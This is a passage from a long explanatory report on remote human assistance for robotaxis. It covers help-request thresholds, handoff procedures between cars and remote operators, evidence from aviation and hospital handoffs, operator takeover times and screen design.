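The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the practice ones, the person answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the objects fully, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen experiment, the robot chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials, just above the target, but completed the task in only 76% because it could not always carry out the chosen step. It asked for help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% for a simpler method whose plans were equally good.

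For a robotaxi, the bigger weakness is that the guarantee is an average over all scenarios. A robot could meet an 85% target by succeeding at every common task while failing at every rare one. Stricter targets also need much more data. By the same formula, a 99.99% target requires at least 9,999 practice scenarios. With fewer, no cutoff can guarantee the target, so the robot has to ask for help every time.

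*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) tries to reduce needless questions. When the model scores actions poorly, the sets of candidate actions become too large and the robot asks for help too often. In the paper's method, the model lists what the person might have meant, with a probability for each meaning, before it scores any action. This made the model less overconfident in situations it could not handle and reduced how often it asked for help.

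Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026) set the threshold for asking for help according to whether the whole task succeeds. They worked with simulated robot arms controlled by models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A separate predictor estimates how far each planned movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds the threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers ran a set of practice tasks at each candidate value and counted the failures. They discarded every value that could plausibly miss the target failure rate, then kept the remaining value that led to the fewest requests for help.

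The robots met their success targets in 11 of 12 settings. On average, they asked for help at 21% to 49% of decision points, depending on the control model. With the model that produced the most requests, success rose from 62.8% without help to 72.0% with it. When the robots asked equally often but at random moments, success reached only 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right moments.

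Requests at these rates would overwhelm any fleet, and the "expert" was another trained program, which has no queue and doesn't get tired. Whenever Liu and colleagues added new examples to the robot's memory, the old threshold lost its guarantee, and they had to recalibrate. That finding does apply to fleets, because a robotaxi company changes its software regularly, and each update can make the existing threshold wrong.

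### Confidently wrong

The cost rule needs a trustworthy value for *p*. A system is *calibrated* if its estimated chances match what happens, so that it is wrong about 2% of the time when it estimates a 2% chance of error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. A car might use one threshold for questions about cones and another for hand signals.

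A machine's uncertainty score has to separate wrong decisions from right ones, as well as be calibrated. A system that gives a 5% chance of error every time, and is wrong 5% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding when to ask for help. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested models that use the first part of a video to predict what a person is about to do. Some ways of combining the models' outputs gave better calibration and others gave better separation, so a designer may have to choose which matters more.

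The most dangerous case is a system that is wrong and confident. In the invented example, suppose a car's true chance of error is 5%, but its software estimates 0.1%. The threshold is 1%, so the car acts alone, at an expected cost of 50, when asking would have cost 10. Lowering the cost of asking wouldn't help, because even if asking were free, the threshold would be 0.5%, which is still above the car's estimate.

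A possible example is Waymo's November 2026 recall of its robotaxis over their handling of closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand. One of the incidents that led California to ban the cars from its freeways involved a Waymo that tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. If the car did not ask for help first, a lower confidence threshold might not have helped, because the software may have read the scene as ordinary slow traffic.

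The natural defense is to require the car to ask for help in certain situations, regardless of how confident its software is. For example, a rule could require human approval before the car passes a police vehicle with its lights on. But the software would still have to recognize the police vehicle, and such rules cover only the dangers that engineers have thought of. Each new rule also adds requests, mostly in situations the car would have handled correctly.

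### How fleets set their triggers

Waymo told Markey that its software contacts an assistant when more context might help, "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". Asking this readily fits the cost rule if asking has little downside, and Waymo has reduced one downside by having the car keep working on the problem while it waits. Waymo says the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an assistant answers.

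Waymo presents this as evidence that the cars rarely depend on people. That is plausible, but "resolved" can also mean that the scene around the car changed and removed the problem, as Waymo explained in 2024. If a double-parked van drives off, for example, the request disappears even though the software hasn't worked anything out. Waymo has not published the share of requests that end this way.

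Requests that resolve themselves still take up an assistant's time if the assistant has already started to study the scene, and the burden is much greater when many cars send requests at once. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested a "confirmation check" first, a precaution from the early days of the service. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a backlog of checks delayed answers, according to Waymo's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025). Waymo then updated the software so that cars would cross such intersections "more decisively", the trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported.

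The rule's threshold for asking stayed the same even though asking had suddenly become much more burdensome. A better design would raise the threshold automatically as the queue grows, at least for questions where a mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone. For dangerous maneuvers, the car should wait or park instead, because a long queue doesn't make the maneuver any safer.

### Why requests per mile is a poor measure of ability

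How often a driving system asks for help is an ambiguous measure of its performance. Waymo told Markey that its requests per mile had fallen materially over time, but withheld the numbers and called the raw count of requests "not material" to understanding how well the system performs. May Mobility wrote that its own figures could mislead because companies don't measure them in a standard way. Both companies also have an interest in keeping these figures private.

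How often a car requests help depends on its threshold for doing so as well as on its driving skill. A company can halve its requests overnight by raising the level of uncertainty that triggers one, without making the cars drive any better. A car whose software always reports high confidence, even when it is wrong, would have the lowest rate because it would never request help. After the blackout update, Waymo's cars presumably request help less often at dark traffic signals. The update may have improved how they interpret power outages, made them take risks they used to refer to a human, or done some of both.

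The rate also depends on where the cars drive. If cars send fewer requests per mile on freeways than in cities, Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in November 2026 will raise its overall rate even if the software stays the same. Expanding into an unfamiliar city could also raise it.

A company could report its need for help as the number of assisted stops or as the number of requests its cars make, including those the cars resolve before an answer comes. Waymo had 161,824 assisted stops in California in the third quarter of 2026. If each involved at least one answered request, and cars still resolved most of their requests before an answer came, the cars must have made more than 320,000 requests in the state that quarter.

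Breaking requests down by type helps only if the totals are known. The share of Motional's requests that concerned unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% to about 6%. If its cars made 100 requests per 1,000 miles in 2022, about 90 of them concerned such obstacles. The later 6% share could then mean that the other 10 requests stayed constant and the total fell to about 11, or that obstacle requests stayed at 90 and the total rose to 1,500. The improvements that Motional describes make a large drop in obstacle requests far more likely. The company also uses plans that people have reviewed as training data, which should reduce repeat questions.

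Requests per mile would be more informative alongside how often the car errs when it doesn't ask and how often a remote assistant's answer changes what the car does. Markey asked all seven companies what share of their remote sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, and none gave a number.

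## The steps of a handoff, from request to resumption

A car's request for help must reach a remote human and an answer must come back, and it must be clear who is driving in the meantime. In an *advice handoff*, the driving system sends the human a question but keeps driving authority throughout. In a *control handoff*, driving authority moves to the human and later returns to the system, and exactly one party must hold it at every moment.

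The distinction between these depends on who carries out the movement, not on the operator's equipment. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the vehicle proposes a path and shows it in the operator's camera view, and the operator follows it by hand. This is remote driving because the human carries out the movement, even though the software helped plan it. An operator who used a joystick only to mark points on a map would be giving advice.

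### An advice handoff, step by step

SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), the guide against which TÜV SÜD audited Waymo, sets out the industry's own procedure. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* lists its three stages: the vehicle collects data, a trigger leads it to request help, and the assistant responds. In the guide's example, construction equipment blocks a car's lane, and temporary lines lead onto the shoulder, where the car normally may not drive. The car sends its camera and sensor data to an assistant, who confirms that it may follow the lines.

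A good deal can still go wrong after the assistant responds. The companies' letters to Markey and research on remote operation suggest a longer procedure:

1. The car reaches a safe holding state.
2. It sends its question, the relevant sensor data and the plan it proposes.
3. Dispatch software routes the request to a human certified to answer it.
4. The human looks at the scene.
5. The human answers in a fixed format.
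6. The car checks the answer against the scene as it is now.
7. The car follows the answer, delays it or refuses it.
8. The car reports back what it is doing.
9. The human leaves the case, and the car continues without help.
10. The car and the operations center log the exchange.

The designer first chooses whether the car must stop before it asks for help. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a study of operations centers by the research organization MITRE, reports that developers said their cars request, receive and act on help at a complete stop. Motional also allows very low speeds. Stopping gives the human time to think, but a truck that stops on a highway to ask for help creates a new hazard, and Rudin and colleagues want companies to plan for remote input to moving vehicles. A truck could ask early, keep driving, and pull off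 the road if no answer comes. The vehicle should already have a safe option when it asks. The J3016 standard describes remote assistance as help with a situation the driving system "cannot manage", and *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that such a situation may itself carry unreasonable risk.

The form of the question determines how much work the human has to do. Rudin and colleagues distinguish *approval*, where the car offers one or more options and the human picks or confirms one, from *input*, where the human supplies the answer, for example by drawing a route around a double-parked vehicle. Approval is probably faster, and the software can't misread the human's choice. It fails when the right answer isn't on the list, so the human needs a way to reject every option. Motional uses both approval and input. Sometimes the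 human starts the exchange, for example by instructing a car to stop or closing an area to the fleet. Rudin and colleagues note that a separate team may handle these cases, because no car has put a request in the queue.

Requests can wait in a shared queue for the next free person, or each person can look after a fixed group of cars. Someone with a fixed group knows a little about each car's trip before the car asks for help. But if two of those cars ask at once, one has to wait, even if a colleague is idle. A small team can also share a queue for one group of cars. Waymo uses a common pool, but a car with an unusual question may still wait while some agents are free, because they don't have the certificate required to answer it. Motional ranks requests by urgency and gives high priority to some that have safety implications.

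The human then needs enough time and information to understand the scene, and should be able to answer "I can't tell" instead of having to guess.

*When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that developers must formalize guidance so that a vehicle can interpret it unambiguously. "Keep left" could mean the left lane or the left side of the cones. A better answer identifies the question it responds to and specifies the action and where it ends, such as "follow the painted lines along the shoulder to the last cone, then return to the lane."

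The remote assistant should stay with a case after sending an answer, because the car may need more help. One Waymo car delayed following a suggested route because of a cyclist, then backed up and needed a second suggestion. If the assistant had already moved on to another car, a colleague would have had to study the scene from the beginning. Someone also has to tell the riders what is happening, which is the last step in Rudin and colleagues' example process.

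The log should record what the human saw as well as what they answered. Interiano explains that at Aurora, recording starts when a specialist opens the assistance tool, and the system links the session to that person's user ID. May Mobility writes every proposal into the vehicle's log and records its agents' screens. Once a session ends, it doesn't keep the raw data that was streamed to the agent, so the screen recording may be the best evidence of what the agent could see.

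### Why advice needs an expiry time and a fresh check

Suppose an answer takes 8 seconds to arrive, which would fit Waymo's "matter of seconds". A pedestrian walking at 1.4 meters per second covers 11.2 meters in that time, about the width of three traffic lanes. Someone who was well out of the way when the car sent its request can be in front of it when the answer arrives.

The timeline below uses Waymo's median US delay of 150 milliseconds each way. The other times are invented. The pedestrian is walking toward the path the operator will suggest.

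| Time | Event | Pedestrian's distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car, stopped behind a parked truck, asks for a way around it | 11.2 m |
| 0.15 s | The request reaches the operations center | 11.0 m |
| 2 s | An operator opens the live video | 8.4 m |
| 5 s | The operator looks at the pedestrian for the last time and starts to draw a path | 4.2 m |
| 7.85 s | The operator sends the path | 0.2 m |
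| 8 s | The path reaches the car | 0 m |

Live video helps because the operator can judge a newer scene than the one that prompted the question. At 5 seconds, the operator sees the street as it was at 4.85 seconds, with the pedestrian 4.4 meters from the path. That picture is 3.15 seconds old when the answer reaches the car. Only 0.3 seconds of the delay comes from the connection, and the rest comes from drawing the path.

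One possible protection is an expiry time, after which the car discards the answer. If a person is *d* meters from the path and can move toward it at *v* meters per second, advice that depends on the path being clear is valid for *d*/*v* seconds. For a pedestrian 2 meters away, that is 1.4 seconds, too short for nearly any human answer. An expiry time therefore can't protect people moving nearby, so the car has to check for them with its own sensors immediately before and while it moves. Motional's letter to Markey describes such a check "at the moment of execution".

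Expiry times are useful for facts that the car can't check. If an assistant reports that a police officer is waving the car through, the permission may last only a few seconds. An answer about which lane the cones close could stay valid for minutes. The clock should run from the moment the cameras captured the scene the assistant judged, because the answer can already be old when the assistant sends it. Some events should cancel an answer at once, such as when the answer is about a parked truck and the truck drives away. May Mobility told Markey that its system blocks expired commands, but it said this in a passage about cybersecurity and did not give the time limit.

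In Waymo's cyclist example, the remote assistant proposed a route and the car decided when it was safe to start. This division seems sensible because a route usually stays correct for longer than a judgment that it is safe to start, so the car could keep the route while it waited for the cyclist to pass. If the route had stopped being correct during the wait, the car should have asked again. Waymo chose this example to explain its system to the public, so it illustrates the design but doesn't show how reliably the car's check works.

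The disagreement about whether remote assistance is safety-critical is mainly about how much a company can rely on this check. The AVSC guide treats remote assistance as not safety-critical because the vehicle keeps full responsibility for driving safely. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that on this view frequent calls for help might be an economic problem but not a safety problem. He sees the danger as a confused car that doesn't call. Rudin and colleagues recommend that companies instead develop, test and run remote assistance as safety-critical until they have enough evidence that it adds no risk.

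The MITRE position is more convincing for answers that the car can't verify. In the AVSC's own example, the car can detect an excavator on the shoulder but requests help because it can't determine whether it may drive there at all. If the assistant wrongly says yes, an obstacle check won't catch the mistake. The Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus in Austin also acted on a wrong answer.

### Handing over control

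A control handoff needs two more steps, one in which the human accepts authority and one in which the software takes it back. Maria-Magdalena Wolf and Frank Diermeyer's group at the Technical University of Munich found no published description of the whole process, so they asked nine experts to write one. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, gave each expert a template that ran from self-driving to remote operation and back. Five of them worked on remote driving, and their combined process runs as follows:

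1. The car recognizes a problem, notifies the operator and brings itself to a safe state.
2. The operator assesses the scene and takes over, using a control mode that the car offers and approves.
3. The operator drives while the car monitors the driving and can intervene.
4. The operator brings the car back to a safe state and requests self-driving.
5. The car checks whether it is confident enough to drive, accepts, and resumes.
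6. The operator watches for a while and then disconnects.

Most of these steps came from only one to three of the five experts, and nobody tested the full sequence on a road, so it is best read as a careful proposal.

Control passes between the software and a human, in either direction, only when the car is in a safe state. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) cites a warning by Cummings and colleagues that it would be unsafe to require a remote operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds. Tesla's takeover procedure is consistent with this condition, and its driving system also has to grant the operator access. Tesla did not tell Markey how control returns to the software. The return needs as much care as the takeover, because the software has to resume from a position that a human chose, possibly close to the obstacle it could not handle earlier.

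An unreliable connection makes it hard for the car and the operator to agree on who is driving. If the car offers control, the operator accepts, and the acceptance gets lost, the operator starts to steer a car whose software is still driving. Adding another confirmation doesn't solve this, because that message can get lost too. Computer scientists call this the Two Generals' Problem and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee agreement.

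The practical solution is to keep a single record in the car of who has control. The car accepts an operator's commands only while the record lists that operator, and it takes back control to make a safe stop if the commands cease. This prevents the car from following two drivers at once, even if the operator is briefly mistaken about who has control.

Automatic braking is still possible when one party has exclusive control. The Munich experts let the car intervene while a human drives, and a designer can give both parties the power to stop the car because two stop commands don't conflict the way two steering commands do. But stopping on a railroad crossing can be dangerous, so the software needs rules for where it may stop.

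### How handoffs fail

The same basic failures occur in both kinds of handoff, though they look different on the road. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Failure | In an advice handoff | In a control handoff | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both act | The car finds its own way past a truck, then receives a path drawn for its old position | The software steers right while the operator steers left | Cancel the question once the car moves; keep one record of who drives |
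| Neither acts | The assistant answers and leaves, but the car can't use the answer and keeps waiting | The operator lets go before the software has accepted control | The human stays until the car confirms |
| The answer is late | A pedestrian has entered the suggested path | The car turns after it has passed the gap | Expiry times and fresh checks for advice; low speed and a stop on a poor connection for driving |
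| The human answers a different question | Asked whether the car may use the shoulder, the assistant confirms only that the painted lines lead there | The operator clears the lane when the car needed a place to let a rider out | The answer states the action, and the car shows what it is about to do |

A misunderstood question may be the hardest of these failures to notice, because the answer arrives on time and in the right format, and is correct for the question the human had in mind. If the answer is only "yes", neither side can detect the misunderstanding from it.

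Advice handoffs can also leave it unclear whose judgment should prevail. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) observes that it is clear who has control in remote driving, but that in remote assistance the human and the car should each sometimes override the other. Its example is a human guiding a car into a wall, which the car should not allow. A company can settle much of this in advance by deciding which of its software's reasons for refusing advice an assistant can override. For instance, an assistant might be able to override a rule against crossing a double yellow line, but not a refusal based on a detected obstacle.

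### Evidence from cockpits and hospitals

Pilots who share a set of controls have long faced the first two failures in the table. Flying magazine explains that confusion over who has control can leave both pilots trying to fly the aircraft, or neither. AOPA's *You have the flight controls* describes a practical exam in which the candidate's hands and feet crept back to the controls during a demonstration until the other pilot could feel the inputs.

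The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends a spoken exchange. An instructor says "You have the flight controls", the student answers "I have the flight controls", and the instructor repeats the first phrase. A visual check confirms that the student has them. When the student hands control back, the student keeps flying until the instructor has claimed control aloud. In an emergency, the instructor can skip the exchange, take the controls and announce it.

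US Navy training material, reproduced in Navy Flight Manuals' *Assuming Control Of The Aircraft*, requires a similar three-way exchange. The material requires the word "controls" and forbids "it", which could refer to anything.

The FAA supports its claim that the procedure is proven by noting that misunderstandings about who had control had contributed to numerous accidents. This shows that the problem is real but doesn't measure how many accidents the spoken exchange prevents.

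Hospitals have better evidence on handoffs, because researchers counted errors before and after a change in procedure. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) examines how trainee doctors at nine pediatric programs in the United States and Canada passed patients to the next shift. The doctors learned a fixed format called I-PASS: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who restates the important points. The program also included workshops, role-playing, observation with feedback and a publicity campaign.

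The researchers measured errors for six months before the program and for the same six months of the year after it, covering 10,740 admissions in all.

| Outcome | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower |
| Preventable harmful events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower |
| Harmful events that nobody could have prevented, per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 | No significant change |
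| Spoken handoff time per patient | 2.4 min | 2.5 min | No significant change |

Better handoffs should not affect harm that nobody could have prevented, and that harm stayed stable (third row). This makes it less likely that the improvement came from healthier patients or less recording in the second period. The hospitals also started the program in three waves, so a single outside event is a poor explanation for the improvement.

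The study still can't prove that I-PASS caused the improvement, because it didn't include any hospitals without the program over the same period. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the program had started, although the doctors who classified the incidents did not. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, even though handoffs improved at all nine. Because the hospitals introduced everything together, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the receiver's restatement, the fixed format or the extra attention.

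*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), a later study of 705 electronic handoffs, was less encouraging about outcomes. Eight of nine targeted elements were still notably better after 18 months, but readmissions and the complications the researchers tracked did not change significantly. Many things besides handoffs affect readmissions, so a real benefit could have been too small to detect. A robotaxi company should likewise count wrong maneuvers and stuck cars, and not assume that a well-completed form means a safer handoff.

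The hospital percentages don't transfer to cars. A doctor takes over a patient for a whole shift after a conversation of more than two minutes, while a remote assistant may deal with a car for a few seconds. Several features of the protocols do seem useful for machines:

- The party giving up control keeps it until the other has accepted, as in the cockpit.
- The receiver restates the message. A car can draw the path it is about to follow on the assistant's screen before it moves, which would expose a misread answer.
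- The message includes a contingency plan, such as "go around the truck, but wait behind it if traffic approaches". The car then needs fewer follow-up questions.
- Each command has one fixed wording with one meaning.

A remote operator can't look across a cockpit or feel another person's hands on the controls, so the screen has to show who has control. Experts in Wolf and Diermeyer's study rated 57 pieces of information from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). Showing who has control averaged 1.5 to 2.0 for remote assistance, depending on the stage, and 1.2 to 1.8 for remote driving. The prototype screen built from these ratings changes from green to blue when the car needs human input.

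Restating an answer takes time, because the car has to send its planned path back and wait while the assistant looks at it. That delay may be too much trouble for a question about whether a rider has left the car, but it seems justified before a car drives onto a shoulder or into an oncoming lane.

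## What an operator needs in order to take over or answer well

A remote assistant who opens a request usually sees the street for the first time, with traffic already moving. To answer well, the assistant needs *situation awareness*, which a widely used model by human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perception of what is present, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what will happen next. Suppose a car has stopped behind a delivery van. The assistant notices that the van's rear doors are open (perception), concludes that its driver is unloading (comprehension), and expects the driver to step into the road with a handcart (projection).

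An operator who joins late has the most trouble with projection, or predicting what will happen next, because it depends on movement. A single image shows where things are, but the operator needs time to judge their speed. The operator also can't know about a cyclist who passed behind a van ten seconds earlier and hasn't come out yet.

### How long it takes to understand a scene

Most of the evidence comes from drivers who take back control of an automated car they are sitting in. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. *Takeover time* runs from the request to take over, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, but individual conditions averaged anywhere from 0.69 to 19.79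 seconds.

Drivers who were holding a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer on average. Drivers were 1.00 second faster on their second takeover in the experiment than on their first. Those who had more time took 1.35 seconds longer, probably because they used it to check their mirrors and settle into position. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a short takeover time as a design goal in itself. In some of the experiments they reviewed, drivers with little time reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering severely. The average takeover time also leaves out participants who never reacted, so it makes drivers' performance look somewhat better than it was.

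An average is a poor basis for setting warning time, because about half of drivers may need longer. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of Southampton University found that 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* treats takeover time as only the minimum that a sufficient time budget must cover.

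Touching the controls is only part of taking over. Three experiments examined how long people need to check the traffic, understand it or steady the car:

- Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a motorway simulator. Some of them read articles or played Tetris on a tablet until the car asked them to take over.
- Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated videos of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each video, participants placed the surrounding cars on a view from above and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own.
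- Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured how steadily 37 drivers kept their lane after a simulated car returned control to them.

| What the person has achieved | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First braking, steering or button press (average) | 2.7 s | Zhang and colleagues |
| 90% of heavily distracted drivers have looked at the road | 3–4 s | Kuehn and colleagues |
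| 90% have hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s | Kuehn and colleagues |
| 90% have switched off the automation | 7–8 s | Kuehn and colleagues |
| First glances at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Number and positions of nearby cars: little further improvement | 7–12 s | Lu and colleagues |
| Relative speeds of nearby cars: still improving | 20 s | Lu and colleagues |
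| Steady position in the lane | 35–40 s | Merat and colleagues |

Most of the distracted drivers switched off the automation several seconds before they checked what was behind them or how fast they were going, so they were in charge of the car before they understood the traffic around it.

The speed result may not hold for larger speed differences. The cars in the videos differed from the viewer's own speed by at most 2.5 meters per second, about 6 mph, and a car approaching much faster would presumably stand out sooner. More worryingly, participants who felt they had enough time weren't significantly more accurate than those who felt rushed, so an operator's sense of being ready is an unreliable sign that they have understood the scene.

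These times don't transfer directly to remote staff. An assistant at a desk expects requests and usually deals with a stopped car, which should make the job easier. But even a driver absorbed in Tetris can feel the car move and may remember the road, while an assistant has neither advantage. Participants in the experiment by Lu and colleagues watched a single monitor with a narrow view and no useful sound. The paper lists this as a limitation for studying drivers, but it makes the experiment a better match for remote work. Its 7 to 12 seconds is probably the most useful rough guide to how long an assistant needs to take in the layout of moving traffic. Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" from request to answer may be enough to decide which lane some cones close, but it leaves little time to judge a busy junction.

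### Experiments with remote operators

Researchers have begun small studies of people who see the vehicle's surroundings only through a screen. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 licensed drivers took over a simulated car from the console of a surgical robot, which gave them a limited view of its surroundings. The researchers varied whether the car's alarm was true or false and whether another car was approaching in the other lane. To measure situation awareness, they paused the simulation to question participants about the scene, and also used participants' self-ratings and driving performance.

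Including false alarms in the experiment is useful because an operator who assumes every request is correct doesn't need to understand the scene. An earlier version also included heavy rain, which the researchers dropped because it had no significant effect. That version had only seven participants, so it is weak evidence that rain doesn't matter to remote operators.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment closer to continuous watching. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University sat at several displays and reported hazards around a simulated vehicle. In one scenario the vehicle was a car surrounded by eight other vehicles, and in the other it was a drone surrounded by 14 other drones at three altitudes. Participants wore a vest that vibrated on the part of the chest or back that matched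 the hazard's position.

Evidence from drivers suggests what such a vest might achieve. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers reacted 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual-only request, though this comes from only a few studies. Signals that also gave the direction of the hazard did not make drivers react any faster. Direction might still help them choose a better response, which takeover time doesn't measure. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) treats reaction time, the driver's own rating of the takeover and its objective quality as separate outcomes, and studies of remote operators would benefit from doing the same.

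### Watching all the time or answering on request

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, determined in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The operator was looking down toward a cell phone. The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach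 News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Smart Cities Dive reported that the system recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

An alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late for most people, since the average takeover time is more than twice as long and the car would still have needed time to brake. The operator could have helped only if already watching the road. The drive had lasted about 19 minutes, so long hours at the wheel don't explain the lapse. The operator was also watching a video, which is more than a gradual loss of attention, and a single crash can't show how often conscientious operators miss something. But Uber was relying on one person's unbroken attention, with little to protect the public if that attention failed. Less than five months earlier, the company had cut its test crews from two people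 to one, and its test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019).

Monitoring automation is difficult even when no phone distracts the driver. In the simulator study by Kuehn and colleagues, drivers whose only task was to monitor the automation still reacted later than manual drivers. This fits Bainbridge's argument that people are poorly suited to watching a machine that rarely fails.

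Answering on request removes most of this burden. An assistant can look away between cases and then give full attention to a specific question. Waymo and Tesla both use this approach.

When remote assistants respond only to requests, nobody is looking for mistakes the software fails to detect. Such an assistant could not have helped in Tempe, because the car didn't identify the danger until it was too late to request help. A service that works this way must therefore leave every urgent hazard to the driving system. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If so, better software would have given far more protection than an alarm to the operator.

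Zoox's letter to Markey describes an arrangement in between, in which staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" for a car until it asks for help. Someone looking at the status of a whole fleet could notice a car that has stood still for ten minutes without asking, but is unlikely to notice a pedestrian in front of one of the cars in time to help.

### What the screen should show

An operator who joins late can recover some of the missing history from the car's recordings. Lu and colleagues provide good evidence that seeing this history helps. They showed two groups the same final traffic scenes after lead-ups of different lengths, and the group that saw the longer lead-up judged speeds better in 23 of 24 scenes and positions better in 20. A replay should therefore help a remote assistant too, but the live scene keeps changing while the assistant watches the recording. Faster playback,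 or trails showing where each road user has just been, could provide much of the same information in less time.

The screen should also show the car's interpretation of the scene alongside the raw video. Zoox's tool shows staff what the car sees and hears and what it intends to do. An operator who saw only a drawing of classified objects would share the software's mistakes. In Tempe, such a drawing would have shown Herzberg as something other than a pedestrian, while a clear camera image might have shown a person with a bicycle.

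The operator's screen should show the speeds of nearby vehicles, because people are slow to judge speed and the car's sensors can measure it directly. Drawing an arrow on each vehicle, with a length that represents its speed, would save the operator much of the 20 seconds or more that Lu's participants needed to judge speeds.

The operator also has to know what the car plans to do if it gets an answer and if it doesn't. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the question. For remote driving, one expert interviewed by Wolf and Diermeyer stressed that the vehicle must signal to the operator when self-driving is available again. Without that signal, an operator may keep driving longer than necessary, or try to return control to software that can't accept it.

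A frozen image of a quiet street looks much like a live one, so the operator's screen should show the age of each image and give an obvious warning when the video stalls. If a car has several cameras, each feed needs its own age display, because one can freeze while the others continue.

Finally, the display should distinguish space the sensors have found to be empty from space hidden from them. The area behind a parked truck may look clear on a map because the car has detected nothing there. Shading that area would remind the operator that it could hide a child. Some information is missing by design. Motional's agents have no access to cameras or microphones inside the cabin, so they can't see whether a passenger is about to open a door.

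Putting all of this on the screen at once would slow the operator down. A designer can match the display to the type of request. For a question about cones, the operator needs the forward view and the proposed path, while for a proposal to reverse, they need the rear cameras and the blind areas. The operator should still be able to open the other views, in case the car has misclassified the problem.

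### Giving commands or steering

A *command-based interface* lets the operator choose an instruction, such as "pass on the left" or "wait", which the software carries out. Tener and Lanir designed and evaluated one in *Guiding, not Driving*. *Introducing ROADS* compares several ways of directing an automated vehicle through road works. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) instead evaluates direct remote driving of full-size vehicles in the field, using a bird's-eye view that combines data from different sensors.

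The two approaches demand different kinds of situation awareness. An operator choosing which side to pass a parked van on mostly needs to know the layout of the scene, and the software can judge speeds and choose when to go. An operator who steers also has to judge speed and continuously correct the car's position. The drivers tested by Merat and colleagues needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, even with a full car cabin and a wide view. They were driving at motorway speed, so a remote driver at 10 mph should have an easier task, but still can't look away until the car has stopped or the software has taken over.

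Commands work less well when none of the available ones fits the problem, or when the software has misread the scene and rejects every useful one. Steering the car remotely then gives the operator more freedom, but it requires a good view of the space around the car. A bird's-eye view could help, since Tesla's remote operators have hit a parked SUV and a dumpster in tight spaces at about 1 mph or less.

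A fair comparison would test both interfaces on the same stuck cars and record the time taken, the number of unresolved cases, and any contact with obstacles. Participants would also need to practice first, because a test with beginners could favor the interface that is easier to learn over the one that works better for trained staff. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, one earlier takeover made drivers about a second faster.

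### Training

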